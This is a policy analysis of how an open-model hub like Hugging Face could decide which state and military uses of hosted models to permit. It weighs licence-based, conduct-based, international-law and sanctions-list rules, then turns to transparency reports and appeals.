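Many armies use open models, including the armies of countries where Hugging Face operates. The American company Scale AI built a version of Llama for US national security agencies. Mistral, a French maker of open-weight models, works with France's armed forces. Ukrainian developers have retrained public image-recognition models so drones can stay on a target after losing their radio link. Chinese military researchers have done similar work, and Russian groups have used open models for espionage and propaganda. The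 best-documented Israeli case involves a hosted service rather than an open model.

Model makers have tried to control military use through licences, with inconsistent results. Meta's licence bans military use, but Meta has made exceptions for US agencies and later for allies, including France. DeepSeek's early licence banned all military use, but the company released its R1 model in 2025 under a standard licence without that ban. Qwen2.5-Coder's licence was similarly permissive, so APT28 did not break it merely by being a military unit.

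A hub that relies on licences to decide which armies may use a model leaves that decision to the model's maker. Hugging Face's content policy forbids material that violates an applicable licence. If the company enforced every licence strictly, it would be enforcing Meta's preference for American and allied forces. It would also be enforcing Chinese law, because the licence of the Chinese model Baichuan 2 forbids users to break Chinese law.

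#### A rule based on conduct

A hub could instead list forbidden acts, such as breaking into other people's systems or running fake news sites, and apply the list to every government. Technology companies have applied such rules to friendly states. In 2022 Meta removed a network of fake accounts that it linked to people associated with the US military.

In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after the Guardian reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it does not allow mass surveillance of civilians in any country. It investigated using its own business records, without reading the customer's data, so a provider can sometimes enforce such a rule without breaking its promise of privacy. But the case depended on journalists with inside sources,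 and a hub will seldom have such help.

The main objection is that this rule treats an invaded country like its invader. If Ukrainian intelligence used a hosted model to steal documents from a Russian ministry, the hub would have to cut it off too. That seems unfair, but it would do Ukraine little practical harm, because Ukraine could run the same model on its own servers. A hub that made an exception for Ukraine would soon have to decide which side deserved one in much less clear-cut wars.

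#### A rule based on international law

International law could supply a standard that no single government controls, but it has separate rules on whether a state may fight and how it may fight. In March 2022, 141 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, so a hub would have good grounds under the first set of rules for refusing any service that helps Russia's war. LAMEHUG might still be acceptable under the second set, which does not forbid spying on an enemy's ministries.

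Most wars lead to no such vote, and courts are slow. Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia at the International Court of Justice took 14 years. A hub cannot wait that long, and its staff are not qualified to decide such cases themselves.

International law still sets a minimum. The UN guide notes that humanitarian law also applies to companies in armed conflict, and that managers and staff who breach it can face criminal or civil liability. If a hub learned that an army was using its hosted model to select civilians for attack, it could not treat continued service as an ordinary business decision.

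#### A rule based on the home government's list

The simplest rule is to refuse service to anyone the hub's own government has sanctioned. The hub has to do this anyway, the names are public, and elected governments are more accountable for foreign policy than a company's moderators. But a hub that followed only this rule would allow nearly anything an allied agency did.

A hub may also have more than one home government, and they can disagree. In 2025 the United States sanctioned several judges of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. One of them, Nicolas Guillou, is French, and France objected. A hub with offices in both countries would have to refuse services to Guillou because of the American sanctions, while the army under investigation could remain a customer.

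The table shows how the three rules would apply to hosted inference. The verdicts under international law are the least certain.

| Operation | Conduct | International law | US list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian military intelligence steals a Ukrainian ministry's documents | Forbidden | Spying is not itself a war crime, but it serves an unlawful war | Forbidden |
| Ukrainian intelligence does the same to a Russian ministry | Forbidden | Probably allowed as self-defence | Allowed |
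| A US agency summarises intelligence reports | Allowed | Depends on what the agency does with them | Allowed |
| A Chinese military hospital sorts medical records | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed, unless the hospital is listed |
| An Israeli unit analyses the phone calls of a whole population | Forbidden if the hub's list covers mass surveillance | Probably violates privacy rights | Allowed |

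The conduct rule is the most practical of the three, because a hub might actually receive the evidence needed to apply it. Deciding which conduct to list is still a political choice. GitHub's list of technical harms leaves out much espionage, and a list that covered hacking but not surveillance or targeting would favour armies that rely on the latter two. Sanctions law would still apply, so a hub could not treat all states equally.

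### Public reports and appeals

Outsiders can check whether a hub applies its rules evenly only if it publishes what it does. Hugging Face has a public collection of takedown requests from governments and industry, which contained ten requests by November 2023. But it redacted the request about the Xi Jinping model and restored part of the text only after journalists covered the case. It published no request for a second, related removal. GitHub publishes such requests in full. When a Beijing industry association asked it to remove similar voice models in 2021, GitHub posted the letter and apparently left many of the models available outside China.

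Hubs should report more than takedown requests. Srikumar and colleagues suggest publishing regular figures on usage and violations. For state operations, it would be useful to report how many warnings the hub received, which countries' agencies they concerned, who sent them, how quickly the hub acted and how often it was wrong. The hub should also disclose when it makes a model harder to find. Gorwa and Veale point out that hubs can do this without anyone outside noticing.

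Even accurate figures could mislead. A report that listed ten Russian operations and no American ones might mean only that Western security firms had reported the Russian ones, so the source of each warning matters. A hub would have to withhold some details until an investigation ended. US law also limits what companies may disclose about national security requests, often to broad ranges, so a US hub could not be fully open about its own government.

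Intelligence officers are unlikely to appeal a hub's decision, because they would have to explain who they are. Appeals are mainly for people the hub has mistaken for them, such as the owner of a stolen token or a researcher whose model resembles an attack tool. Users in the EU are already entitled to reasons for a decision. Hubs should give reasons to every user, along with a review by someone who did not make the original decision. If the evidence is a secret government assessment, the user cannot answer it, so the hub should prefer a step it can reverse, such as suspending the account, to deleting the user's work.

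An outside panel could review the most disputed cases, as Meta's Oversight Board does for Facebook and Instagram. Hugging Face noted in 2024 that calls for collective boards to decide on model releases had gone unanswered. A panel would be expensive for such a small company, but Nvidia could easily afford one and would need it more. Fortune (2026) asks whether Hugging Face can stay neutral between hardware makers under Nvidia's ownership. People will also ask whether it can stay neutral between governments if a company that depends on US export licences decides which of them have misused a model.
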